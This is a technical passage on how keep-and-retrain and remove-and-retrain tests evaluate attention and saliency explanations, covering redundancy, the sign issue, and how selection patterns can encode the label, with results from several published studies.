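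### Two elements, four outcomes

Suppose each input has two elements, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the original model uses only the first, which its attention selects. In a copy task, the two elements are always equal, and the label is the same number. A new model trained on only the first element is always right, but so is one trained on only the second. Removing the first element therefore doesn't reduce the new model's accuracy, even though the original model's output depended entirely on it.

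In an exclusive-or task with two independent elements, the label is 1 if exactly one element is 1. The original model must use both, because given either element alone, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A fresh model can therefore only guess, whether it is given only the first element or the input with that element removed.

The table adds two simpler tasks in which one element is the label and the other is noise.

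| Task | Elements the original model uses | Accuracy with only the first element | Accuracy without the first element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | First | 100% | 100% |
| Exclusive-or | Both | 50% | 50% |
| Label equals the first element | First | 100% | 50% |
| Label equals the second element | Second | 50% | 100% |

The two tests produce all four combinations of success and failure. They lead to the same conclusion about the selected element only in the last two tasks, where the elements neither duplicate each other's information nor need to be combined.

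The difference can also be written in terms of task information. Let X_S be the selected elements and X_R the rest. Keep-and-retrain concerns I(X_S;Y), the information in the selected elements by themselves. What removal destroys is

$$I(X;Y)-I(X_R;Y)=I(X_S;Y\mid X_R)$$

The right side is the information the selected elements add when the rest are known. In the copy task, the first element carries one bit by itself but adds none when the second is known. In the exclusive-or task, it carries none by itself but adds one bit when the second is known.

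Claim A, that the kept elements contain enough information to solve the task, is about those elements alone, so keep-and-retrain is the right test for it. Removing them tests whether the remaining elements lack that information. The exclusive-or task also shows that failing the keep-and-retrain test may depend on how many elements are kept, since a rule that keeps both elements passes. Deciding whether two sentences contradict each other is similar, because it requires both sentences.

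### The image benchmark

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* made removal a standard test. Hooker and colleagues used three collections of photographs: ImageNet (1.28 million training images), Food 101 (about 76,000 images of dishes), and Birdsnap (about 47,000 images of birds). The networks were convolutional, and none of the scoring methods used attention.

The three basic methods for scoring each pixel are the plain gradient and two variants of it, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the image changes gradually from black to its real colours. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Each basic method also has ensemble versions, which score 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad averages these scores, SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad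 takes their variance. Two controls, a random ranking and a filter that gives high scores to edges, do not use the trained network.

The table gives accuracy in percent on Food 101, where networks trained on intact images reach 84.5%. The ensemble rows use the plain gradient.

| Ranking | Top 10% kept | Top 50% kept | Top 50% removed | Top 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.1 | 76.0 | 75.8 | 68.4 |
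| Edge filter | 69.1 | 78.2 | 78.9 | 69.6 |
| Gradient | 78.8 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 82.4 | 83.9 | 83.8 | 80.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 77.3 | 78.3 | 77.3 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.3 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 73.1 | 80.2 | 64.8 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 74.2 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 15.7 |

Lower accuracy is better under removal, and the three basic methods did worse than random on all three datasets, except for guided backpropagation at the smallest selection size. SmoothGrad did even worse, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad far outperformed everything else. Hooker and colleagues concluded that the commonly used basic methods are no better than a random guess at finding important pixels.

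The same methods perform well when the fresh network receives the pixels they select. With the top 10% of pixels, the three basic methods beat random selection by 9 to 14 points on Food 101, 4 to 7 on ImageNet and 20 to 25 on Birdsnap. Integrated gradients reaches 82.4% on Food 101 with that 10%, close to the result for intact images. The widely cited "no better than random" result is therefore misleading for claim A.

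Hooker and colleagues report the keep-and-retrain results in a supplement, where they call the test a "far weaker discriminator" between methods. On ImageNet, accuracy ranged only from about 71% to 73% across methods when the top half of the pixels was kept, but from 39% to 72% when it was removed. Hooker and colleagues infer that it is easier to find pixels worth keeping than pixels whose removal lowers accuracy the most.

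This range is narrow partly because a random half of the pixels already gives 69% accuracy on ImageNet and intact images give 77%, so a good selection can gain only eight points. A damaging removal, by contrast, can lower accuracy almost to zero. Smaller selections leave more room for improvement, as the Birdsnap results show. If nearly any half of an image is enough for the task, every method should score nearly the same on a test of claim A.

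### Scattered and concentrated selections

In the table, the scores for keeping and removing differ in spread and, more strangely, rank the gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad in exactly opposite orders.

Redundancy can produce such a reversal. Suppose two yes-or-no cues determine which of four classes an image belongs to, and each cue appears in two places. One method selects both copies of the first cue, and another selects one copy of each cue.

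| Selection | Accuracy on the selected half | Accuracy on the remaining half |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies of the first cue | 50% | 50% |
| One copy of each cue | 100% | 100% |

The second selection scores better when the fresh model receives only the selected elements, because this test rewards variety. The first scores better when the fresh model receives everything else, because removal rewards a selection that leaves no copy behind. Observations on photographs partly fit this explanation. Hooker and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image.

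Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested the effect of shape without any scoring method. They erased either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from photographs of birds, and retrained:

| Share of the image erased | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
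| Accuracy, random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Removing a solid rectangle of pixels gets a far better removal score than removing scattered pixels, even though neither choice uses any information about a trained network. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so most of the picture stays legible when the gaps are scattered but not when they form a solid block.

They then blurred the score maps of real methods before ranking the pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average removal score in 76 of 81 comparisons. On unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) had found a similar effect on CIFAR10 in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. The two methods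 with the smoothest maps did slightly better than their own method, and smoothing their own maps closed the gap.

Song and colleagues studied images and warn that the bias may take a different form in text. It still matters for Transformers that process images, because their elements are square patches. Removing the most attended patches tends to remove solid areas, and this alone could make an attention map score better than a pixel-based method in a removal test. A fair comparison would score both methods on patches of the same size.

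Besides redundancy, the way removed elements are filled in may also make the two tests disagree. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) ranked eight gradient-based methods on CIFAR10 by both tests. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.01 when they replaced the removed pixels with a fixed colour, and 0.61 when they replaced each one with a slightly noisy average of its neighbours. They attribute much of the original disagreement to label information in the shape of the removed regions. They also write that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels without being equally good at finding important ones.

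### Rescoring after each removal

Madsen and colleagues tried to fix the removal test for text. In their example, the review "The movie is great. I really liked it," a model may rely only on "great", so a faithful explanation would give "liked" a low score. But a new model trained without "great" can learn to use "liked" instead, and accuracy stays high. The removal test can't distinguish this case from one in which the explanation picked a useless word. Redundancy may also explain a result in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), where removing the features with the highest scores did about as much damage as removing the others.

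Their solution, Recursive ROAR, computes new scores after every removal:

1. Score the words with the current model and mask the top 10%.
2. Train a fresh model on the masked texts.
3. Score the remaining words with this fresh model, and mask the next 10% as well.
4. Repeat until every word is masked.

In the copy task, the first round removes the first element. The fresh model then has to use the second, so a faithful scoring method ranks it highest. The next round removes it, and accuracy falls to 50%. Madsen and colleagues checked the procedure on the image benchmark's artificial data, where the four informative numbers repeat each other. When they used a linear model's weights as scores, Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as the correct ranking, but plain ROAR did not. Hooker and colleagues had already recommended this rescoring for very simple models that ignore some of their inputs,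 but considered it unnecessary for deep networks.

The main experiment covers eight datasets. Two are sentiment tasks (SST and IMDb), two use long hospital records (Diabetes and Anemia), and one asks how two sentences are related (SNLI). The other three, called bAbI, are artificial question-answering tasks that require one, two or three sentences from a passage. To compare methods, Madsen and colleagues plot performance against the share of words masked, and summarise each curve as

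$$\frac{\text{area between the random curve and the method's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and performance with all words masked}}$$

If random masking leaves 80%, the method's masking leaves 70%, and masking everything leaves 50%, the ratio at that point is 10/30, or 33%. A ratio of zero means the method does no better than random masking, and a negative ratio means it does worse. The table gives the results for a BiLSTM with one attention layer.

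| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Diabetes | 67 | 57 | 34 | 11 |
| IMDb | 30 | 3 | 28 | 33 |
| SNLI | 37 | 19 | −11 | −14 |
| SST | 16 | 8 | 28 | 38 |
| bAbI-1 | 67 | 66 | 71 | 59 |
| bAbI-2 | 75 | 66 | 67 | 35 |
| bAbI-3 | 78 | 73 | 54 | 26 |

Attention beat random masking on all eight datasets, though only barely on Anemia. It had the highest score on five datasets. It also scored higher than the plain gradient on all eight, but the uncertainty ranges overlap on five. Integrated gradients did clearly better than attention on SST and clearly worse on four other datasets. Madsen and colleagues conclude that attention can be faithful, and that no method is consistently best.

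These results do not carry over to Transformers. Madsen and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a Transformer, but did not evaluate its attention because there is no agreed way to combine many heads into one score per word. The other methods performed very differently on the two models. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored −14 with the BiLSTM and 57 with RoBERTa.

Rescoring made the biggest difference on Diabetes, where the records are repetitive and exceed 2,000 words. There, Recursive ROAR showed that the gradient was better than random for both models, while removal without rescoring did not. Rescoring after each 10% step does not fully solve the problem, because one copy of the same information can still keep another in that step from being removed. On bAbI-3, RoBERTa scored 65% after the top 10% of words by gradient, about 30 words, were masked. It scored 30% after only ten words were masked,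 with scores recomputed after each one.

For claim A, rescoring changes what the test measures. After the first round, the scores come from new models, so the later part of the curve no longer concerns the elements that the original model selected. Madsen and colleagues say that the procedure evaluates a scoring method for a type of model, not for one particular trained model.

### The case for keeping

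Cai and colleagues object to the question behind ROAR. Removing the top-ranked elements destroys accuracy only if the explanation identifies all the elements relevant to the task. But a trained model may not use them all, either because it has learned too little or because it ignores one of two copies. Removing the elements identified by a correct explanation of such a model will leave useful information in the input, and the newly trained model will learn to use it. Keep-and-retrain only requires the top-ranked elements to be useful.

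They also raise a more specific problem, which they call the sign issue. Many scoring methods give negative scores to elements that count against the predicted class. Removal starts at the top of the ranking, so these elements are removed last, although they may be highly informative.

Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs each of wolves, dogs, cats and horses, and grey fur is visible in 80 of the wolves and 40 of the dogs. Grey fur counts in favour of "wolf" and against "dog", so the removal test deletes it from the wolves and leaves it in the dogs. Before the removal, a third of the animals with visible grey fur were dogs. Afterwards all of them are, and the information that grey fur carries about whether the animal is a dog rises from about 0.01 to 0.23 bits. Cai and colleagues prove this more generally for an element shared between classes, assuming the test deletes it wherever it supports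 the other class. Madsen and colleagues describe the same effect in text. If masking removes "bad" only from negative reviews, any review that still contains "bad" must be positive.

Even an element that supports the correct class can get a negative score. A classifier ends with a softmax, which turns one raw score per class into probabilities. Suppose three classes all have a raw score of 0, and an element adds 0.5 to the correct class but 1 to each of the others. The correct class's raw score rises, but its probability falls from 33% to 23%, so the element gets a negative score in an explanation of the probability.

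Cai and colleagues trained networks on three image datasets and ran both tests with 10% of the pixels left. In each pair below, the first figure is the accuracy with only the top 10% of pixels, and the second is the accuracy after removing the top 90%, which leaves the bottom 10%.

| Dataset | All pixels | Random 10% | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.0 | 78.6 | 94.4 / 88.9 | 97.3 / 89.3 | 99.0 / 97.0 |
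| CIFAR10 | 94.4 | 63.3 | 72.6 / 74.1 | 83.5 / 84.2 | 83.9 / 79.5 |
| STL10 (larger photographs) | 80.9 | 60.2 | 60.4 / 62.2 | 62.7 / 65.9 | 72.0 / 60.7 |

In the removal test, as in the image benchmark, every method leaves more accuracy than random removal does. Under keep-and-retrain, every method beats random, although the plain gradient's margin on STL10 is well within the noise. Integrated gradients comes first on all three datasets, as Cai and colleagues expected from its theoretical foundations, but its lead on CIFAR10 is also within the noise.

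On digits, keeping only the top tenth of pixels ranked by integrated gradients preserves essentially all the accuracy. This strongly supports claim A, even though the bottom tenth does almost as well. In one handwritten 7, the pixels with negative scores formed a 1. On CIFAR10, the bottom tenth of pixels ranked by plain gradient or SmoothGrad is about as good as the top tenth, so the keep-and-retrain score alone would make these two rankings look more selective than they are.

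### Weighing the two positions

Cai and colleagues reject the claim that keep-and-retrain distinguishes poorly between methods. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad avoid the sign issue because they produce only positive scores, but the methods they were compared with do not avoid it. Cai and colleagues argue that much of the wide spread in the removal test's results comes from mixing these two kinds of method.

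The published figures from the image benchmark support this. Across all methods, Food 101 accuracy spans 75 points when the top 90% is removed and 16 points when only the top 10% is kept. Among the six methods that produce negative scores, the spans are 14 and 12 points on Food 101, and 17 and 13 on Birdsnap. Removal therefore separates methods of the same kind only slightly more than keeping does.

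The sign issue explains only part of the results. Hooker and colleagues also squared the scores of the basic methods without averaging over noisy copies, which ranks pixels by the size of their scores, regardless of sign. This moved the basic methods from worse than random to slightly better. Cai and colleagues report a similar effect in an example with integrated gradients, where removal by size brought accuracy 6% below random removal. But SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random by more than 50 points on Food 101. Most of that advantage must have another source, and the solid shape of what they remove is a good candidate.

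The argument that keep-and-retrain ranks methods as theory predicts is also weakened by its assumption that integrated gradients is the best method. When Cai and colleagues tested an image Transformer with a variant of their procedure that needs less computation, integrated gradients was barely distinguishable from random in either direction. They offer plausible reasons for the failure, but the theory had not predicted it.

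They overstate what keep-and-retrain measures when they say it tests whether an explanation identifies the features that influence the model's decisions. In the copy task, an explanation that selected the second element would pass with a score of 100%, although the original model never used that element. Their results support keep-and-retrain as a test of claim A, but they don't settle claim B, which is about what the original model relied on.

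### Whether attention has a sign problem

Attention weights come from a softmax and are never negative, so the sign issue can't arise for them in the form that Cai and colleagues describe. Nor can it arise for sums, maxima or rollout, which only add, multiply or compare non-negative numbers. Counting strongly against the predicted class therefore doesn't in itself put an element at the bottom of an attention ranking. If the model relies heavily on both "superb" and "dull" in a mixed review, both words rank high, and the removal test deletes both.

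The drawback is that the ranking doesn't show which words support the prediction. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) checks whether the element with the largest score pushes the output in the direction the score indicates. Methods whose scores all have the same sign, such as raw attention, did worst. This is a serious flaw in an explanation, but it matters little when testing claim A, because the fresh model learns what each word means from the correct labels.

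Scores can also be negative when a method multiplies attention by gradients, as the scaled attention used with FRESH does. A removal test should then rank elements by the absolute value of their scores. The experiments by Madsen and colleagues give some indirect support for this, because all the clearly negative values came from input × gradient and integrated gradients, the two methods whose scores can be negative. But these methods also did best on SST, so signed scores do not always spoil the test.

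The other causes of leftover information still apply to attention. A head that ignores word order gives two identical words the same weight, so a removal test would tend to delete exact copies together. But "dull" and "two stars" can get different weights even though they reveal the same verdict, so the test may remove one and leave the other for the fresh model to use.

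## When the selection pattern gives away the answer

Suppose every film review in a dataset begins with the word "film" twice. A selection rule keeps the first "film" if the review is negative and the second if it is positive, and replaces all the other words with a mask token. A new model trained on the masked reviews classifies them with 100% accuracy. Since "film" is the only word it receives, it must be using the position of that word to tell negative reviews from positive ones.

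This accuracy is no evidence for claim A, that the kept elements contain enough information to solve the task. All the task information is in the selection pattern, the set of positions that the rule kept, and none is in the kept word itself. Researchers say that such a pattern encodes the label. Keep-and-retrain is vulnerable to encoding because the fresh model learns from thousands of patterns produced by the same rule and can pick up any regularity in them. A rule that keeps 10 of 100 words has about 17 trillion possible patterns, enough to encode about 44 bits, and a positive-or-negative label needs only one bit.

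### Moved information and added information

The rule in the example depends on whether the review is negative. If it determines this from the review itself, it computes the reduced text from the full text alone, so the reduced text can't contain more task information than the full text. In that case, encoding only moves information from the dropped elements into the selection pattern. The rule drops the word "dull", but the position of "film" still indicates that "dull" was in the review.

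A selection rule that also receives the correct label can add information that isn't in the text. Suppose the reviews are so vague that even a perfect reader of the full text would judge only 80% of them correctly. A rule with access to the labels could still encode each label in its selection, and the fresh model would reach 100% accuracy.

Attention weights depend only on the input and the trained network, so the correct label of a test text cannot influence them. Some other methods must be given a class to explain. *Don't be fooled* (2023), a paper on label leakage in explanation methods, separates methods such as FastSHAP, whose scores depend on the input and a label, from methods such as REAL-X, which uses only the input. Supplying the correct label can add a lot of information that isn't in the input, but supplying the class that the original model predicts adds none, because that prediction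 is computed from the input.

If the original model has memorised the labels of its training texts, even its attention to those texts may reflect the labels, whether or not the words reveal them. The fresh model could then learn to rely on patterns that are less informative in new texts, which would probably lower its test accuracy.

### Selectors that learn to encode

The clearest cases of encoding come from systems that train a selector and a classifier together. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that the best solution for such a system keeps at most one element per input if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many elements as classes, and the training objective penalises every additional element kept. The selector does the classification itself and passes the result to the classifier through its choice of position.

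One such system is L2X, which Chen and colleagues proposed in *Learning to Explain* (2018). Jethani and colleagues trained it on images of handwritten digits and let it keep only one of the 784 pixels in each image. To find out how much information the kept pixel contains by itself, they used a separate classifier, EVAL-X, trained on images with a random half of the pixels missing. The pattern of missing pixels is unrelated to the label, so EVAL-X can't learn to infer the label from it.

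| Method | Accuracy of the method's own classifier | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selections |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels | 97.8% | – |
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE, another jointly trained system | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X, which trains its classifier on random selections | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy. Images with only one pixel almost never occur in EVAL-X's training, so unfamiliarity may have somewhat lowered its accuracy of 11.4%. The conclusion holds either way, because one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits 96% of the time. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's classifier reached 75% and EVAL-X only 54%.

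Encoding can also hide that a selector has dropped one necessary element while keeping other useful ones. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, a model predicts mortality in patients with chest pain. If troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, doctors need cardiac imaging to judge the severity of the disease, while for patients with normal troponin a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector that keeps only the more useful scan reveals whether troponin is normal, so the classifier doesn't need the measurement itself. Someone reading the selections would wrongly conclude that troponin doesn't affect the prediction. On artificial data in which one element determined which of the others mattered, L2X kept that element in 24% to 62% of inputs, depending on the dataset, while REAL-X kept it in every input.

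Jethani and colleagues point out that retraining does not solve this problem, because the new model can learn how the selection pattern encodes the answer. Their argument is about remove-and-retrain, but it applies equally to keep-and-retrain.

Joint training creates an incentive to encode the answer in the selection pattern. Attention-based methods, including FRESH, lack that incentive, but their selections can still encode the answer by accident. In the upper layers, the network computes attention from vectors that already mix information from the whole text, so the weights can reflect a prediction the network has largely made.

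### Encoding through the choice of words

A selection can encode the label even when every kept word looks like sensible evidence. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding in terms of conditional dependence. Let S be the positions that a rule keeps in some input and *a* the values it finds there. The selection encodes if

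$$p(y\mid x_S=a,\ \text{the rule chose } S)\neq p(y\mid x_S=a)$$

In words, someone who already knows the kept values still learns something about the label from the fact that the rule chose them.

Suppose "superb" occurs in 100 reviews, 80 of them positive. The 20 negative ones also contain "dull", which occurs mostly in negative reviews. A rule with access to the full texts selects "superb" in the 80 positive reviews and "dull" in the 20 negative ones. Only 80% of the reviews containing "superb" are positive, but all the reviews where the rule selects it are. A new model trained on these selections is therefore more accurate than the words alone would justify, and inspecting the selections would not reveal this. By this definition, many rules that use a whole text to choose a few words probably encode to some degree.

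Puli and colleagues show that a selection without encoding contains all the informative inputs that the rule used to produce it, a property they call "what you see is what you get". They also prove that common scores such as ROAR, the accuracy of FRESH-style snippet classifiers, and EVAL-X do not rank selections without encoding above selections with it, while their own score, STRIPE-X, does. They used STRIPE-X to examine a large language model's explanations for the sentiment of film reviews. According to the final version of *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, these explanations encoded the label even though the prompt asked for ones that did not.

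*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows how EVAL-X can fail. In one experiment, the researchers reduced each film review to the words most typical, in the training data, of the label that a BERT model predicted for it. This rule uses nothing about the model except its prediction. EVAL-X classified 61.5% of the reviews correctly from one such word, 83.7% from ten and 92.4% from a hundred, while BERT classified 92.5% correctly from the full reviews. Hsia and colleagues count a drop of more than 10% as detection, so the rule went undetected when it kept ten or more words.

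They see this as a failure of EVAL-X, which is fair, since it is meant to detect encoding. The result also reflects how hard it is to separate encoding from evidence. Words typical of positive reviews are evidence for a positive verdict, so a rule that selects them after the verdict will often select the same words as one that selects them before.

Tests without retraining have this problem too, because a network can easily recognise reduced texts. Hsia and colleagues trained a second BERT model to distinguish full reviews from the selected words alone and from reviews with those words removed. Whenever it recognised a reduced text, their system replaced the original model's confidence with a number that improved the test score. This raised the comprehensiveness of attention, which is the drop in confidence when the selected words are removed, from 0.18 to 0.89. The predictions and explanations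 for full reviews stayed the same.

### Leakage through the shape of the mask

Rong and colleagues worked out how much of a retraining result comes from the pattern. Let M be the pattern and X′ the reduced input after something has filled the gaps. Then

$$I(X';Y)=I(X';Y\mid M)+I(M;Y)-I(M;Y\mid X')$$

The left side is the information the fresh model can use. The first term on the right is the information in the element values once the pattern is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the pattern alone. The last is the information the pattern still adds once the filled input is known. Rong and colleagues call it the mitigator because it offsets the pattern's contribution.

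If the filler marks the gaps, as a mask token or a colour that occurs nowhere else does, anyone can reconstruct the pattern from the filled input. The pattern then adds no information beyond that input, so the mitigator is zero and the pattern's information counts in full. In the opening example, the values contribute 0 bits, the pattern contributes 1 bit and the mitigator is 0, so the fresh model receives the one bit the task requires.

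Rong and colleagues give an example for remove-and-retrain in which the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so the test removes it, but this leaves a hole on the same side. A new model trained on these images gets the answer from the hole's position, so accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score. Leakage therefore makes a selection look worse under removal and better under keep-and-retrain. They also found significant leakage with popular scoring methods on real images.

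The proposed remedy is to use fillers that make the pattern hard to infer. If the filled image and the pattern both depend on the label, they share at least some information about it, so the aim is to make them independent apart from that. The mitigator then roughly cancels the pattern's contribution, and the score mainly reflects the element values. One such filler is the noisy average of neighbouring pixels, which brought the rankings from keeping and removing elements closer together.

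Their test using this filler is called ROAD, for Remove and Debias. It skips retraining because they found that retraining made no significant difference with the new filler, and this saves up to 99% of the computation. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, applies ROAD to three ImageNet classifiers to counter leakage. ROAD can't replace keep-and-retrain as a test of claim A, because it measures what the original model does with the filled images. But its filler works just as well for building the reduced datasets of a retraining test.

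### Logic datasets with a known answer

With photographs or reviews, nobody knows exactly how much the kept elements reveal about the label, so it is hard to tell how much of a newly trained model's accuracy comes from the pattern of which elements were kept. For *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024) therefore built artificial datasets from logic gates. The simplest has eight inputs, each true or false. Two feed an AND gate, two an OR gate and two an exclusive-or gate, and a top-level gate combines the three results into the label. The other two inputs do not affect the label. The dataset contains all 256 input combinations, so truth tables show exactly when a set of kept inputs determines the label.

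They trained small convolutional networks and two-layer Transformers, scored the inputs with 12 methods, and trained new networks on the high-scoring inputs, for a total of 33,600 networks. Their main results use only original models with 100% test accuracy. The new networks were often more accurate than is logically possible from the kept inputs alone.

Some of this excess comes from lucky guessing. If both inputs of an AND gate are missing, the result is undetermined, but guessing "false" is right three times in four. On average, such guessing could account for the excess when the top-level gate was AND or OR, but a large gap remained when it was exclusive-or.

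Schwenke and Atzmueller looked for encoding more directly by searching for cases where identical evidence led to different answers. Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of *a* and *b*, while *c* is irrelevant. The rule keeps *a* = 1 and drops *b* in two inputs, but keeps *c* in only one of them. If the fresh model gives the two inputs different answers, and both match the original model's, the difference can only come from *c*. They found such cases with every method, most consistently on the datasets with four possible values per input and exclusive-or at the top.

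*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) added plain attention, which was not among the 12 methods, and extended the study to 21 datasets, 14 methods and 404,880 networks. The table gives averages over all datasets, again for original models with perfect test accuracy.

| | Attention | Attention rollout | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs in which a needed element scores below an irrelevant one | 48% | 35% | 26% |
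| Fresh model's accuracy above the logical limit (points) | 28.8 | 27.0 | 22.3 |
| The same gap after allowing for guessing (points) | 13.0 | 12.6 | 14.0 |
| Same relevant values but different answers | 11.5% | 14.9% | 11.2% |
| Same values at one decisive gate but different answers | 20.8% | 36.2% | 22.1% |

These three methods ranked highest overall in the study, so a poor choice of method doesn't explain the figures. For attention, the fresh models' accuracy was almost 29 points higher than the share of cases in which the kept inputs logically determine the answer, and guessing explains only a little more than half of that gap. A selection that often misses necessary elements can therefore still get a high keep-and-retrain score.

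These figures may not apply directly to other tasks. The smaller datasets leave only a few dozen combinations for testing, and the results varied widely between models. Attention showed no leakage into the irrelevant inputs in many of the simpler settings, and only the datasets that mixed all three gates produced leakage with every method. Those datasets are also the largest, and Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect that size matters, but they do not know why the encoding occurs. They also argue that images and text rarely involve exclusive-or relations, which were the hardest case for most methods, so the effect may be smaller there.

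### A better score without more information about the model

Encoding inflates the evidence for claim A. Song and colleagues describe a separate problem with claim B (that the original model relied on the kept elements). A selection can score well without reflecting the model at all.

Their argument starts from a theorem about processing. Let Z stand for the original model and the scoring method, A for the map of scores they produce for an input X, and Ã for a version of that map after some step that uses nothing but the map itself. Then

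$$I(Z;\tilde{A}\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

Blurring is such a step, and so is replacing each score with the highest in its neighbourhood. Using the highest score improved the removal score in 74 of 81 comparisons, and blurring improved it in 76. Under ROAD the counts were 76 and 78, so a better filler did not remove the effect. The comparisons cover three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal rates, and some of the improvements were very small.

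Song and colleagues distinguish this effect from leakage of the label through the mask. It comes from the shape of the holes, as in their comparison of random rectangles with random pixels. Blurring the maps gave a clear result except with Grad-CAM, whose maps come from a coarse grid inside the network and changed less when blurred.

They also construct a minimal example in which the processing step removes all information about the model and the evaluation score still improves. Each input has two independent elements, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label equals the first. Half of the models treat the first element as important and half the second. The important element gets a score of 2 and the other gets 1, so one can tell from the scores which kind of model produced them. The processing step then replaces the first element's score with the sum of the two, which is always 3,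 and the second's with slightly less than 3. The new scores are the same for every model, so they contain no information about it, and the first element, which equals the label, always ranks highest.

Song and colleagues analyse only removal. The last two rows of the table adapt their example to keep-and-retrain by training the fresh model on the top-ranked element instead of the other one.

| Test and scores | Model that treats the first element as important | Model that treats the second as important |
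|---|---|---|
| Removal, original scores | 50% | 100% |
| Removal, processed scores | 50% | 50% |
| Keep-and-retrain, original scores | 100% | 50% |
| Keep-and-retrain, processed scores | 100% | 100% |

Lower accuracy is better in the removal test, so the processed scores are perfect in both tests. In the adapted version, a rule that always keeps the informative element passes no matter what the model does. This result is correct for claim A, because the kept element does determine the label, but it is no evidence about claim B.

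### The pattern-only control

The most direct way to check whether the kept positions give away the label is to train a fresh model on the pattern alone, with every kept element replaced by 1 and every dropped element by 0, and compare it with the majority-class baseline. In the opening example, this model would score 100%, which would expose the encoding. The comparison should also include a model trained on patterns from random selection, because every pattern reveals the length of the text, which may itself help to predict the label.

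In the example of the invented film reviews, the most attended tenth of the words gave 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for always answering "positive". If a pattern-only model reached 61%, it would have found almost nothing in the positions that could explain the 88% result. If it reached 80%, the pattern could explain most of that result. The words might still contain enough information by themselves, since the words and the pattern can carry the same information. Subtracting one accuracy from the other would not show whether they do. Subtracting the minimums from Fano's inequality would not show it either, because the difference between two minimums is not a minimum for the difference between the true amounts.

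A pattern-only model also can't detect an encoding that depends on which tokens the rule keeps. Hsia and colleagues describe a selector that keeps a full stop for positive predictions and a comma for negative ones. If the two marks occur in similar places, a model that sees only their positions can't tell the predictions apart. The table compares three checks on the examples of encoding so far.

| What the rule keeps | Does a pattern-only model detect it? | Does closing the gaps stop it? | Does EVAL-X detect it? |
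|---|---|---|---|
| "film" at position 1 or 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A full stop or a comma | No | No | Yes |
| "superb" or "dull", depending on the verdict | No, if their positions vary | No | No |

### Hiding the pattern from the fresh model

Closing the gaps means deleting the dropped elements and moving the kept ones together. In the opening example, both kinds of review then become the single word "film", and the fresh model can only guess. If a threshold decides which elements are kept, their number still varies and can reveal the label, so a top-k rule, which keeps a fixed number, is safer. Closing the gaps also destroys legitimate information about where the kept elements were. In the task with objects on the left or right, that position is the answer. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the earlier result came from encoding.

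Another approach is to replace the hidden elements with realistic values instead of a fixed one. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) explains why a fixed value is risky. Suppose a café sells ice cream only on warm days, when the temperature is at least 25°C. If a selector replaces the temperature with 0 on every warm day and keeps it on cold days, 0 becomes a code for "warm". The classifier then predicts sales perfectly, but the temperature appears unimportant on exactly the days when the café sells ice cream.

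Ellinson and colleagues instead replace dropped values with random draws. Ideally, the draws would come from the distribution of the missing values given the kept ones, so that a classifier could not tell filled inputs from real ones. That distribution is hard to model, so in practice they draw each value separately from those observed for the same element. A classifier can still exploit this, but only by learning how the elements normally go together and detecting combinations that don't fit. They found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated elements.

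Random filling works better for tables with a few dozen columns than for a review with 90% of its words missing. With such a review, the fresh model would receive nine random words for every real one and could not tell them apart. Its accuracy might drop sharply even if the kept words contain enough information. Even realistic filling wouldn't correct a biased choice of words, because "superb" would still be kept in every positive review that contains it.

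Schwenke and Atzmueller used interpolation to fill the gaps between kept steps in time series. This hides most gaps without adding noise, but the mask values at both ends of a series still show where the first and last kept steps are. The filled stretches are also straight lines, so a network may learn to find the kept steps at the bends.

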